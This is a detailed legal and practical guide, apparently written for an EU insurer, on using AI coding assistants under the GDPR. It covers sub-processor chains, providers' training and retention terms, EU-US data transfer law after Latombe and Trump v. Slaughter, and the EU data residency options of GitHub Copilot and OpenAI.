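In Opinion 22/2024, the EDPB answers questions from the Danish data protection authority about long chains of processors. It says the controller should have the name, address and contact person of every company in the chain readily available, along with a description of its task. This applies whatever the risk of the processing. If developers use Claude through Copilot, the insurer's list must include GitHub, its model suppliers and hosts, and any further company they bring in to handle the data. The processor should supply this information without being asked and keep it up to date.

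The insurer may need the names to answer its own customers. In *RW v Österreichische Post* (C-154/21), the Court of Justice held in January 2023 that people who ask who received their data are normally entitled to the recipients' actual identities. A policyholder whose record was in the billing log could therefore ask for the name of the model host, and "providers of IT services" would not be enough.

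The agreement can require specific or general authorisation for new sub-processors. With specific authorisation, the provider needs the customer's approval for each company and may not use it if the customer does not reply in time. With general authorisation, the provider tells the customer about a change and may go ahead unless the customer objects. Standard agreements for online services commonly use general authorisation, so the insurer should send these notices to someone who will read them. It should also check what happens if it objects, because objecting to a single model supplier could be expensive if the only remedy is to cancel the whole service.

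As controller, the insurer must always check that each company in the chain offers sufficient guarantees, and the check should be more thorough when the risk is high. It can rely on information from its processor unless that information is incomplete, inaccurate or raises questions. The EDPB does not expect the insurer to collect every contract in the chain, but recommends sampling the contracts between processors and asking for a particular one after a data breach or if there is doubt about compliance.

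For code completion in a repository that contains only synthetic test data, the list of companies and a recent independent audit report might be enough. If an agent can open claims files, the insurer should ask for the relevant terms between the tool maker and the model supplier, and compare the bans on training and the retention periods in particular. A tool maker's promise to store nothing is of limited value if its supplier keeps prompts for 30 days. The tool maker remains liable to the insurer for its sub-processors' failures, but the insurer is still ultimately responsible for the processing.

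### Training, retention and human review

The table shows the main terms of three providers. Anthropic's terms date from May 2026, and GitHub's and OpenAI's terms date from March 2026, with GitHub's training change taking effect in April.

| Plan | Trains on code? | How long it keeps prompts and answers | Article 28 agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | If the user's setting is on | 5 years with training on, 30 days with it off | No |
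| Claude Team, Enterprise and API | Only if the customer opts in | 30 days as standard; zero retention for approved customers | Yes |
| Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ | Unless the user opts out | No period stated for training data | No |
| Copilot Business and Enterprise | No | Not kept for completion and chat in the editor; 28 days for the command line and cloud agent | Yes |
| OpenAI personal plans, including Codex | Unless the user opts out | Usually until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | No |
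| OpenAI business plans and API | Only if the customer opts in | 30 days as standard for the API | Yes |

Google and Amazon also treated free and paid versions differently in March 2026. The free version of Gemini Code Assist collected data for product improvement by default, while the Standard and Enterprise versions did not use prompts for training. Amazon Q Developer opted Pro customers out automatically, but free users had to opt out separately in the web console, the editor and the command line.

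Anthropic's May 2026 page gives 30 days as the standard retention period for API customers, but in documentation from December, Anthropic says that API features do not retain conversation content by default, except with certain models. The December documentation also describes a separate store that companies can access through the Compliance API, a tool for monitoring their own users. Transcripts of local Claude Code sessions stay there for six years by default, unless the organisation sets a shorter period or has zero data retention for those sessions. The insurer should therefore get written confirmation of the retention period for its own account and for each store.

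The defaults for personal plans changed twice in under a year. According to a copy of its Claude Code policy from 24 August 2025, Anthropic kept feedback transcripts for 30 days and did not train generative models on them. Four days later, the company announced new consumer terms. By 12 September, Anthropic's *Data policies* set a five-year retention period for transcripts sent with the bug-report command and for the data of consumers who allowed training. Existing users had to make a choice by 8 October to keep using the service, and the training switch was on by default. A pre-selected switch is not consent under the GDPR, so Anthropic would need another lawful basis for training on data from users who left it on.

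Since 24 April 2026, unless a user opts out, GitHub may train on prompts, accepted suggestions, code around the cursor, comments, file names and how the user moves around a repository. It may share these data with Microsoft and other affiliates, but not with outside model suppliers. If a user opts out, GitHub stops collecting data for training from that point on. GitHub kept the setting of users who had already opted out of data collection for product improvement.

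GitHub also promises not to train on private repositories "at rest", meaning their stored contents, but this does not cover private repository code that Copilot puts into a prompt. GitHub excludes interactions in repositories owned by an enterprise account from training. This gives some protection if an employee uses a personal plan at work, although the employer would still have no data processing agreement for that use.

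Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* is a useful model for employers. It allows Copilot to be used for university code only through licences the university manages. Before using a personal plan for that code, staff must turn training off and get written approval.

A provider that is barred from training on prompts may still let people read them. OpenAI, for example, allows authorised staff and specialist contractors to review business customers' API data to investigate abuse. Anthropic's December documentation mentions a setting that turns off human review, but customers who use it cannot submit new batch jobs, which process many requests together. The insurer should ask each provider who can read prompts, for what reasons, and whether it keeps a record when they do.

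### Zero data retention and its exceptions

Zero data retention reduces how much data a provider could later disclose, lose or read. Anthropic's version for Claude Code is not part of the standard Enterprise plan, and administrators cannot turn it on themselves. According to Anthropic's *Zero data retention*, the company must approve each organisation separately. The arrangement does not cover developers who sign in with personal accounts, so the insurer should use the administrator setting that restricts logins to its own organisation.

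Misuse checks are one exception. If Anthropic flags a session for breaking its usage policy, it may keep the prompts and answers for up to two years. Even under zero data retention, Anthropic also keeps the results of its automated safety checks. The insurer's security team could plausibly trigger a flag with legitimate work, such as testing whether an attacker could break into the claims system.

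Some features need stored data. On the API, Anthropic keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they expire, batch jobs for 29 days, and data from its code-execution service for up to 30 days. Recent versions of the tool that fetches web pages use code execution by default, so zero retention does not cover them unless the customer changes a setting. Anthropic warns API customers not to rely on the system to block such features. Claude Code on the Enterprise plan is safer in this respect because Anthropic's servers disable features that need stored prompts.

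The list of exceptions changes too. In June 2026 Anthropic warned that prompt caching, which saves work by reusing earlier input, might override zero retention. The December table lists caching as covered, with a note that the system holds cached data only in memory for a short time. An approval for "zero data retention" should therefore name the permitted features and the date of the terms.

A customer that wants to use the Claude Fable models can accept their 30-day retention in one API workspace, a separate area for a team or project, and keep zero retention in the others. The insurer could therefore give one team the newest model without giving up zero retention for everyone else. Some customers can instead use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, an arrangement that puts the data for safety checks in the customer's own storage.

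Court orders can also override a provider's normal deletion periods. On 13 May 2025, in copyright litigation brought by The New York Times and others, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI challenged the order and lost. The order affected ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as API customers without zero data retention, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu.

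The duty to preserve new logs generally ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the parties that the court approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already preserved and continue preserving those of certain accounts the publishers had identified. For more than four months, a customer with an ordinary API account could not rely on the usual 30-day deletion. This created a conflict for customers in the EU because Article 28 lets a processor keep data after the contract ends only if EU or member state law requires it. Zero retention protected the customers who had it because OpenAI held no logs of their requests.

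### A privacy scorecard and what has changed since

AL-Maamari (2025), in *Can You Trust Your Copilot?*, published in September 2025, compared the privacy documents of five assistants. The study scored each assistant on 14 criteria, with 0 for not met, 1 for partly met and 2 for fully met. The criteria fall into three groups, and two experts set the weight of each group by dividing 100 points among them:

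- **Data governance and legal compliance**, 32.5%: five criteria, including a clear processing agreement and explicit consent for training.
- **Technical safeguards**, 42.5%: five criteria, including encryption and the filtering of secrets.
- **Transparency and user control**, 25%: four criteria, including clear retention periods and a public model card (a document describing the model).

AL-Maamari calculated each total by multiplying the share of available marks earned in each group by the group's weight and adding the results. Google Gemini came first with 89.25 out of 100, followed by Anthropic Claude with 81.88, GitHub Copilot with 78.75, Amazon Q Developer with 72.38 and OpenAI's models with 68.

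Four of the five providers left it to users to keep passwords, keys and personal data out of prompts. One provider told users in its policy not to enter "any data you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". The study does not name the fifth provider, but it was probably Gemini, because Gemini's total score is possible only if it scored nine out of ten for technical safeguards.

The weights reflect the judgment of two people. Oddly, full marks for a public model card add 6.25 points, almost as much as the 6.5 for explicit consent to training. The study scored what providers wrote in mid-2025 without testing what their software did. Several of the terms it scored have since changed, so its scores are a poor basis for choosing a tool now.

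The clearest change is in Anthropic's consumer terms. AL-Maamari found that Claude was the only one of the five assistants to ask users to opt in to training, and recommended it to organisations for that reason. Anthropic announced its new terms after the study's mid-2025 snapshot but before the study was published. If Claude originally had full marks for consent, half marks would lower its score by 3.25 points to 78.63, just behind Copilot, and no marks would lower it to 75.38.

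Copilot's position has also changed. The study listed it among the services that trained on personal users' code unless they opted out, but GitHub said in its notice that it would begin training on those users' interactions in April 2026. The earlier setting covered product improvement. AL-Maamari also marked OpenAI down because court-ordered retention contradicted its promises of deletion, but this criticism applies much less now that the order has ended.

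The finding on secrets has held up better. GitHub's notice describes filters for data used in training, and Anthropic removes recognisable keys from transcripts that users share after a survey. Neither measure stops a password from reaching the model in an ordinary prompt.

Consent for training matters less to the insurer than the ranking suggests, because the insurer would buy a business plan, and the provider does not train on business customers' data by default. AL-Maamari's advice to prefer enterprise plans still fits the current terms of all five providers. The 14 criteria are a reasonable starting point for the insurer's own checklist, provided the insurer scores the agreement it will sign and gives most weight to the clauses that affect its customers' data.

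## Sending personal data to the United States

To send personal data to a US company, the insurer needs a legal basis under Chapter V of the GDPR as well as a good data processing agreement. In December 2026 it can still use either the Data Privacy Framework or standard contractual clauses. The framework takes less work, but the Court of Justice struck down both of its predecessors and is now considering an appeal against this one.

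### Four checks for each recipient

The insurer should go through these checks for every company that receives personal data from the assistant.

1. Is there a transfer? Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021*, the recipient abroad must be a separate controller or processor. Remote viewing is enough, for example when a support contractor in Seattle opens a log stored in Frankfurt. If one of the insurer's own developers reads the log on a trip to Boston, there is no transfer, because no other organisation receives the data.
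2. Is the recipient certified under the Data Privacy Framework? The US Department of Commerce publishes a list, which had more than 3,700 participants in November 2026 according to Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*. The insurer should look up the legal entity named in its contract and check that the entry is active. For developers' account records, it should prefer a certification that includes human resources data, because European regulators read that category more widely than the Department does.
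3. If the recipient is not certified, do standard contractual clauses apply? The Commission's 2021 clauses come in modules. Module Two covers a controller sending data to a processor, and Module Three covers a processor sending data to another processor. The parties may not weaken the text, but they must complete annexes on the data and security measures.
4. If the insurer relies on the clauses, what does its transfer impact assessment show? It must give the parties good grounds to believe that the destination's law and practice will not stop the recipient from keeping to the clauses.

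The assessment should describe the actual transfer, including the data, the companies in the chain, the storage period and the laws under which authorities could demand access.

Much of the legal analysis for transfers to the United States already exists. President Biden's Executive Order 14086 of October 2022 limited intelligence collection and gave people in the EU a way to complain about it. Christakis, Propp and Swire (2026) point out in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism* that these safeguards apply whichever transfer tool the exporter uses. The EDPB therefore lets exporters who use standard contractual clauses rely on the Commission's 2023 analysis of the safeguards.

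Without those safeguards, the assessment would be much harder to pass. Encryption can protect a backup stored in the United States if the customer keeps the key, but it can't protect a prompt in the same way, because the model needs the prompt in readable form. In its recommendations on supplementary measures, the EDPB could not identify an effective technical measure for cases where a cloud provider needs readable data and public authorities have excessive powers to access it.

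### Copilot with a Claude model

Suppose the insurer buys GitHub Copilot Business and a developer selects a Claude model. The prompt goes to GitHub and then to the company that hosts the model. GitHub has certified to the framework, and its data protection agreement also contains the standard clauses. The insurer should still check the list, because companies must renew their certification every year.

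| Step | Is it a transfer from the EEA? | What the insurer should look for |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer to GitHub in the US | Yes | Active certification, or Module Two clauses and an assessment |
| GitHub to the model host in the US | No, but the rules on onward transfers apply | A contract that requires the same level of protection |
| Model host to a support company in a third country, such as India | No, but the rules on onward transfers apply | The country, the task and the terms for sending data there |
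| Insurer to a tool maker's subsidiary in Ireland | No | An ordinary data processing agreement |
| That subsidiary to its US parent | Yes | The parent's certification, or Module Three clauses and an assessment |

The model host does not necessarily need its own certification, because GitHub can bind it by contract. If the insurer buys Claude Code from Anthropic instead, Anthropic's own certification matters, but the insurer would have a basis for the transfer even without it, because Anthropic's data processing addendum includes the standard clauses. A transfer to a sub-processor in China would need a separate analysis, since the Commission has made no adequacy decision for that country.

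A European subsidiary that sends the data abroad is the exporter and normally prepares the assessment. The insurer should still ask for it and read it.

### Why Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield fell

The Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems brought the complaints that ended both earlier frameworks. He objected to Facebook's Irish subsidiary sending users' data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could obtain it.

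The first framework, Safe Harbor, dated from 2000. *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe* (Nash, 2025) explains that companies certified that they followed a set of privacy principles, but that this did nothing to limit US surveillance. The Court of Justice declared the Commission's Safe Harbor decision invalid in October 2015, in *Schrems I* (C-362/14).

Privacy Shield replaced Safe Harbor in 2016, with more detailed duties for companies and an ombudsperson for complaints about surveillance. The Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield in *Schrems II* (C-311/18) in July 2020. It found that US surveillance law allowed disproportionate access to personal data, and that the ombudsperson was not independent and could not bind the intelligence agencies. The standard contractual clauses remained valid, but exporters now had to carry out a transfer impact assessment before using them.

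Even excellent security at a provider could not have fixed the defects in either case, because they did not come mainly from how companies handled data. The current framework therefore differs from Privacy Shield mostly in its rules for the US government.

Executive Order 14086 requires intelligence collection to be necessary and proportionate. Someone in the EU can complain through their national data protection authority, which sends the complaint to the United States, where an officer in the intelligence administration investigates first. The complainant can then appeal to the Data Protection Review Court, a body within the Department of Justice whose decisions bind the agencies. Neither the officer nor the court confirms whether the complainant was under surveillance.

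### Latombe and the pending appeal

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the 2023 adequacy decision. The court dismissed the case, *Latombe v Commission* (T-553/23), on 3 September 2025.

On redress, Latombe argued that the Data Protection Review Court depends on the executive that created it. The Attorney General appoints its judges after consulting the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, another executive body. The General Court found the review court sufficiently independent and impartial because of the rules for appointing its judges and the limits on executive supervision, even though the executive had created it.

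The court found that US law permits only targeted data collection inside the United States, according to Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge*. Agencies can collect data in bulk abroad, but the court did not read *Schrems II* as requiring a judge to authorise this in advance. It found that *Schrems II* required at least judicial review afterwards, which the Data Protection Review Court provided.

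The ruling supports the framework as it stands today less strongly than it supports the 2023 decision. The General Court considered only the law and facts of July 2023, as WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* notes. President Trump has since dismissed the oversight board's three Democratic members, and in November 2025 Nash reported that the board lacked a quorum. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, reported that the General Court left it to the Commission to respond to such changes. The Commission must monitor US law and can suspend, amend or repeal its decision.

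Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025 (*Case C-703/25 P*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2025). The appeal focuses on the review court's independence and the lack of prior authorisation for bulk collection, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. On 19 November 2026 Duball reported that Latombe was still waiting for a ruling.

The Court of Justice could decide the appeal without answering either question. The General Court did not decide whether Latombe had standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake to sue. In a discussion hosted by the Cross-Border Data Forum, Christakis argued that the Court of Justice should reject the case for lack of standing. The framework would then stay in force, but the EU's highest court would not have approved its surveillance safeguards.

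### Trump v. Slaughter

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main authority that enforces the EU-US Data Privacy Framework against certified companies, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor (2026) explains. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two FTC commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit the administration's priorities. A statute allowed dismissal only for specific reasons, such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court held that this protection was unconstitutional and that the President may dismiss commissioners at will.

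Schrems's organisation noyb wrote to the Commission the next day. In the letter, *EU-US Data Transfers in light of the Trump v. Slaughter decision* (2026), Schrems argued that the EU treaties require an independent supervisory authority, and that the Commission had accepted the FTC as the US equivalent. The adequacy decision mentions the FTC more than 250 times, and Schrems saw no other US body with broad enough powers to replace it. He also applied the argument to the Data Protection Review Court and the oversight board, and called for an orderly repeal of the adequacy decision with transition periods.

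The EDPB was more cautious. In *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, its chair, Talus (2026), noted that the adequacy decision expressly relies on the protection against dismissal that the Supreme Court had removed. Talus asked the Commission to assess whether the framework still works, but did not call for its repeal.

US and EU officials responded to the criticism at a conference in November 2026, which Duball covered. Alex Greenstein, who directs the framework at the US Department of Commerce, said, "We don't see any sort of practical impact from that decision". The FTC can still enforce companies' promises, and most complaints should end earlier, with the company, an independent dispute body or arbitration. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the ruling mainly concerned the framework's commercial side and did not affect other transfer tools. The Commission's assessment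 was still under way.

Greenstein's answer shows that the FTC can still act, but noyb objects that the President can now dismiss commissioners who act against the President's wishes. In 2010, the Court of Justice held in *Commission v Germany* (C-518/07) that the mere risk of political influence over a data protection authority is enough to compromise its independence. That case concerned authorities inside the EU, and a country outside it needs only essentially equivalent protection, but noyb still has a serious argument on this point.

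Its argument about the Data Protection Review Court is weaker. Christakis and colleagues give three reasons why *Slaughter* does not reach that body:

- The Supreme Court limited Congress's power to restrict the President. The review court's independence comes from rules that the executive imposed on itself.
- The justices expressly left open whether the law may protect certain judges outside the ordinary federal courts from dismissal.
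- The review court's judges have a narrow role and are appointees of the Attorney General, which probably makes them "inferior officers". The Supreme Court left existing protections for such officers in place.

These scholars have a stake in the question because they proposed a design of this kind before the executive order appeared. Even so, they read the ruling more carefully than noyb, which claims that the same logic applies to every executive body. But their defence of the judges' independence applies only while the regulation remains in force. A president can revoke the executive order, and doing so would also give the Commission grounds to withdraw its adequacy decision.

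noyb had not filed its announced challenge by 19 November 2026. In March, MLex (2026) reported that Schrems would decide after the *Latombe* appeal. After *Slaughter*, noyb said it would sue within weeks if the Commission did not act, according to PPC Land (2026), and in August Schrems told IAPP that the complaint was in preparation. The two-month limit for attacking the 2023 decision directly has long passed. noyb would therefore probably have to begin before a national authority or court, as Schrems did in the two earlier cases, and a judgment could take years.

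### Who can order a provider to hand over data

The debate about American providers focuses mainly on two US laws, the CLOUD Act of 2018, which concerns criminal investigations, and Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which concerns foreign intelligence.

| | CLOUD Act | Section 702 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can receive an order | Communication, storage and processing services under US jurisdiction | "Electronic communication service providers", which include cloud companies |
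| Whose data | Anyone's, if the legal test is met | Communications of non-US persons whom the agency reasonably believes to be abroad |
| What the authorities need | For content, normally a judge's warrant based on probable cause; less for some account records | A yearly court approval of the programme, with no separate order for each target |
| How a provider can resist | Ask a court to cancel or narrow the order | Challenge the directive before the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court |

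Congress passed the CLOUD Act while Microsoft was contesting a US warrant for emails stored in Ireland. The act settled that a provider must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control" even if the data are stored outside the United States, but it did not create a new kind of warrant. If prosecutors had a valid warrant for a developer's saved Copilot sessions, GitHub could not refuse just because the server was in Europe. A European provider with enough business in the United States could also come under US jurisdiction.

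Under Section 702, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit a certification and their procedures to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which can approve them for up to a year. The two officials can then direct providers to help collect the communications of chosen targets, and the court can hold in contempt a provider that disobeys an order to comply (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026).

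Agencies select targets by identifiers such as email addresses and phone numbers. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. With a coding assistant, the obvious identifier would be a developer's work account. If an agency targeted that account, it could also receive data about any policyholders in the developer's prompts, even though they were not targets.

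In a 2021 opinion for the German data protection authorities, the US law professor Stephen Vladeck concluded that Section 702 could reach data that US companies hold abroad, even though it has no clause on foreign storage like the one in the CLOUD Act. Storing data on a European subsidiary's servers offers little protection if the US parent can retrieve it. The case for compelling the parent to hand over data is much weaker if it has no technical or legal control over those servers.

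In 2024, Congress also widened the group of companies that the government can compel. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress that the amendment covers "a dizzying range" of US companies and organisations. Anyone carrying out an assessment should not assume that a small tool maker is outside the law just because it isn't a telephone or email company.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection under it can continue until 17 March 2027 because the March 2026 certification remains valid for its full year. Existing directives and the court's power to enforce them last as long as the certification, according to the Congressional Research Service. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that supporters want to renew the law through the annual defence bill. Senator Ron Wyden and other critics oppose renewal without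 major reforms, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026).

The main reform in that debate would require a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. It would not change searches about Europeans, so it would not help the insurer's customers. If Congress lets the programme end, agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would protect Europeans more, but two Senate committee chairs have asked the administration to prepare an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. The CLOUD Act would remain in force in either case.

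Evidence about current practice is also incomplete because the court's March ruling remains secret. On 24 November, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, sued for its release. A senator has said that the court "found major compliance problems" (Rijo, 2026, *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*). An insurer that relies on the clauses should record this in its assessment and review the assessment when the government publishes the ruling.

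### Does US ownership make a provider unlawful?

Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021*, an EU company that hires a European processor with a foreign parent is not making a transfer if the processor keeps all the data in the EU, even if foreign law could oblige the processor to disclose them. If the processor later complies with a foreign demand, that disclosure is a transfer and must have a basis under Chapter V of the GDPR. The EDPB did not adopt the view of some critics that any US-owned provider breaches the GDPR because a US authority could order its parent company to hand over European data.

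When the customer checks the processor's guarantees before signing, it must still consider the risk that a foreign authority will order the processor to disclose personal data. A processor that obeys such an order against the customer's instructions can become a controller for that disclosure.

*Guidelines 02/2024*, which the EDPB finalised in June 2025, explain what happens when an authority outside the EU demands data directly from a company in Europe. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign judgment or order is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. Without one, the company can still lawfully send the data if it has both a legal basis under Article 6 and a ground for transfer under Chapter V, but a US order alone provides neither. If a US parent receives the order and asks its Irish subsidiary for the data, the subsidiary's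 disclosure to the parent must also comply with the GDPR.

The provider can therefore face two conflicting duties. It cannot honestly promise the insurer that it will never comply with a US order, but it can promise to notify the insurer where the law permits, challenge demands that appear unlawful and disclose only what it must. The insurer then has to judge whether these promises are enough for the data in question.

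In July 2022 the procurement review chamber of the German state of Baden-Württemberg held that the mere possibility of access to data through a US parent company amounted to an unlawful transfer. The Higher Regional Court in Karlsruhe overturned the decision that September, because the public buyer could rely on the bidder's promise to keep data in Germany unless it had specific reasons to doubt it.

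In January 2023 the conference of German data protection authorities agreed that the mere risk of a foreign parent company instructing a processor to transfer personal data does not itself count as a transfer. It also said that this risk can mean the processor is not reliable enough, and asked for a demanding examination of the foreign law and the processor's safeguards. This position does not ban every foreign-owned provider.

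French practice also depends on how sensitive the data is. In March 2021 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, refused to suspend the use of a Luxembourg subsidiary of Amazon Web Services by Doctolib, a medical booking service. The data covered vaccination appointments but not the medical reasons for them. Doctolib deleted the data within three months, and a third party in France held the encryption keys. The CNIL has since recommended using providers subject only to European law for the most sensitive databases.

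Under current law, US ownership alone therefore does not make a provider unlawful. While the adequacy decision stands, the insurer may send personal data to a certified company in the United States, so it would be strange if the same company's possible access to data in Europe were automatically unlawful. A restriction can still be justified for particular data. The insurer could reasonably approve a US assistant for code with synthetic test data but not let it read claims files with medical notes, especially because the Doctolib encryption arrangement would not work for prompts that a model has to read.

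### The day after an annulment

A successful appeal by Latombe might not end the framework immediately, because the Court of Justice could send the case back to the General Court. If the Court of Justice annulled the adequacy decision itself, the insurer should expect to act the same day, since the EDPB told companies after *Schrems II* that they had no grace period.

The insurer would first need to find every transfer that relied on the framework alone, including transfers by its processors. In the Copilot example, it would check that the standard clauses in GitHub's agreement take over automatically, then complete a transfer impact assessment. If a tool has no such fallback, the insurer should stop sending personal data until both parties have signed the clauses. It would also need to correct its processing register and privacy notices where they name the framework.

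Other ways of keeping the transfers lawful are unlikely to work. The insurer would need explicit consent from all 200 customers in the billing log before sending it, and the GDPR's exceptions for necessary transfers do not suit an assistant that sends data all day. Any period without a valid transfer tool could lead to a large fine. In 2024 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €290 million for sending drivers' data to the United States for more than two years without one.

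Whether the clauses solved the problem would depend on the Court's reasons. If the Court objected only to the FTC's lack of independence, the clauses should remain usable. Christakis and colleagues point out that European regulators supervise the exporter and that individuals can enforce the clauses themselves. WSGR Data Advisor more cautiously advises companies to consider *Slaughter* in their existing assessments. It also suggests putting the clauses in place now, alongside the framework, so the insurer would not have to negotiate them in a hurry later.

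If the Court instead rejected the safeguards against government access, transfers under the clauses would have the same defect. Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 for continuing to send Facebook users' data to the United States under the clauses after *Schrems II*. The insurer could no longer rely on the Commission's assessment of US law, and it could not use encryption to stop the company running the model from reading its prompts. Unless it could show that the problematic laws would not apply to its transfer in practice, it would have to suspend its use of personal data with the tool and ask the provider to return or delete any data the provider still held.

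## Choosing an EU region with a US provider

The insurer can lawfully use a US provider without an EU region if it has a valid basis for the transfer. A region mainly helps if that basis disappears. If the provider's European subsidiary handles the data entirely within the EU, with no access from outside the European Economic Area, there is no transfer. The insurer could then keep using the provider without interruption if a court annulled the Data Privacy Framework.

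Choosing an EU region does not stop US authorities from compelling a US parent company to hand over data it controls. Cornelißen (2026) therefore argues in *EU-Region für Claude* that a region is the wrong tool for GDPR compliance. He considers it more useful under German tax law, which requires official permission to keep electronic accounts outside the EU. Cornelißen is right about US law but gives too little weight to data transfers out of the EU, which a region can reduce or eliminate. The tax rule seldom affects coding assistants, because they usually process source code, not accounts.

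### The five parts of a residency promise

Providers use the word "residency" for commitments of very different scope. To compare them, the insurer should ask about five parts separately:

1. Storage at rest: where does the provider keep saved conversations, uploaded files and indexes?
2. Inference: where does the model run?
3. Logs and abuse review: where do copies for security and misuse checks go, and who reads them?
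4. Support access: can staff outside the European Economic Area open the data?
5. Third-party features: where do web search, connected ticket systems and similar services process what the assistant sends them?

The table applies these questions to three products. The answers come from GitHub's September 2026 documentation and two OpenAI help pages, *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* and *Where your ChatGPT Business content is stored*. "Ask" means the provider's residency page has no clear answer.

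| Part | GitHub Copilot, EU policy on | ChatGPT Enterprise, both European settings on | ChatGPT Business, European storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage at rest | EU | Europe, for listed features | Europe, plus a temporary US copy of every prompt and answer |
| Inference | EU | The model runs in Europe; some supporting steps may run elsewhere | No location promised |
| Logs and abuse review | "Region-appropriate" storage; ask which region | Logs without content may be elsewhere; ask about abuse review | United States |
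| Support access | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| Third-party features | Ask | Outside the promise | Ask |

European storage in ChatGPT Business does little to reduce transfers. If a developer pasted the billing log into it, the 200 customer records would still go to the United States in the copy that OpenAI keeps for safety and abuse monitoring. The insurer would still need the same transfer basis.

OpenAI's European region also includes Switzerland, which is outside the European Economic Area. The Commission has an adequacy decision for Switzerland, so this should rarely cause problems. However, the insurer should not tell its customers that their data stay in the EU.

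Remote viewing by support staff abroad can be a transfer even when the servers are in the EU, which makes it easy to miss. The insurer should ask whether each access needs its approval and whether the provider records it.

Third-party features can send out more data than a developer expects. An agent investigating a fault may search the web for an error message that contains a customer's email address. With OpenAI, the outside service's storage, privacy and residency terms apply to such data. The insurer should turn off web search and connections it doesn't need, and check each remaining service.

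### GitHub Copilot

GitHub launched regional processing for Copilot in the United States and the EU in April 2026. It covers every generally available feature, including completion, chat, agent mode, the cloud agent, code review and the command-line tool, according to GitHub's *Copilot data residency in US + EU and FedRAMP compliance now available*. Preview features are not covered until their general release.

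The insurer would need GitHub Enterprise Cloud with data residency, a version of GitHub for large organisations. An administrator must then switch on a policy called "Restrict Copilot to data residency compliant models", which is off by default. Until then, Copilot could send code from the insurer's EU-hosted repositories to a model in another region.

When the policy is on, a developer's login works only with endpoints (the addresses that accept requests) in the chosen region. Copilot also removes models that are unavailable there from the menu. Developers whose extension is too old to support the policy get a message to update it. This design is fairly safe because it doesn't depend on each developer choosing the right model.

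In September the EU list had 18 models and the US list had 10. The EU list included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, while the newest OpenAI model on the US list was GPT-5.3-Codex. European customers still had fewer models than customers with no regional restriction, because neither list included Claude Fable 5 or Kimi K2.7 Code, which Copilot offers elsewhere.

The list also changes quickly. Between July and September, GitHub added four models to the EU list and removed six:

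- Added: GPT-5.6 Luna, Sol and Terra, and Claude Opus 5.
- Removed: Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and MAI-Code-1-Flash.

A team that had tested its work on Gemini 3.1 Pro would have had to switch models within two months. The insurer should therefore approve at least two models for each kind of work, so that developers do not turn to an unapproved tool when a model is removed.

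### ChatGPT, Codex and the OpenAI API

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, comes with ChatGPT plans. On ChatGPT Enterprise, data residency controls where OpenAI stores content, and inference residency controls where the model runs. Inference residency is available only to eligible customers who already have data residency in the same region. It covers the Codex desktop app and command-line tool. Neither setting covers the web version of Codex, and OpenAI says it disables unsupported features in these workspaces.

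Inference residency applies only to work on graphics processors, the chips that run the model. OpenAI may use ordinary processors outside Europe to extract text from an uploaded PDF or Word file, route requests and coordinate steps between services. If a developer uploads a fault report as a PDF, a server outside Europe could process the customer's name in it before the text reaches the model in Europe. The insurer should ask OpenAI which of these steps handle readable content. If any do, the insurer still needs a legal basis for the transfer.

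Changes to the inference setting apply only to new conversations. Developers should close old sessions after an administrator changes the region, or a long-running task may continue under the previous setting.

OpenAI extended European storage to ChatGPT Business in September 2026. According to ICTjournal's *OpenAI ouvre aux PME la résidence des données en Europe* (2026), customers have to choose the region when they create a workspace and cannot add it to an existing one. The article also reported that people with a private workspace could upgrade and move its contents, but OpenAI's help page now rules out moving personal workspace data into a Business workspace with data residency. A small company should therefore expect to start with an empty workspace.

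The API has had a European option since February 2025. McKay reports in *OpenAI Introduces European Data Residency for Enterprises and Developers* that it processes requests in Europe with zero data retention, but that customers cannot move an existing project to it. The insurer would have to create a new project and replace the access keys in every developer's settings. Any program that still has an old key will keep using the old project.

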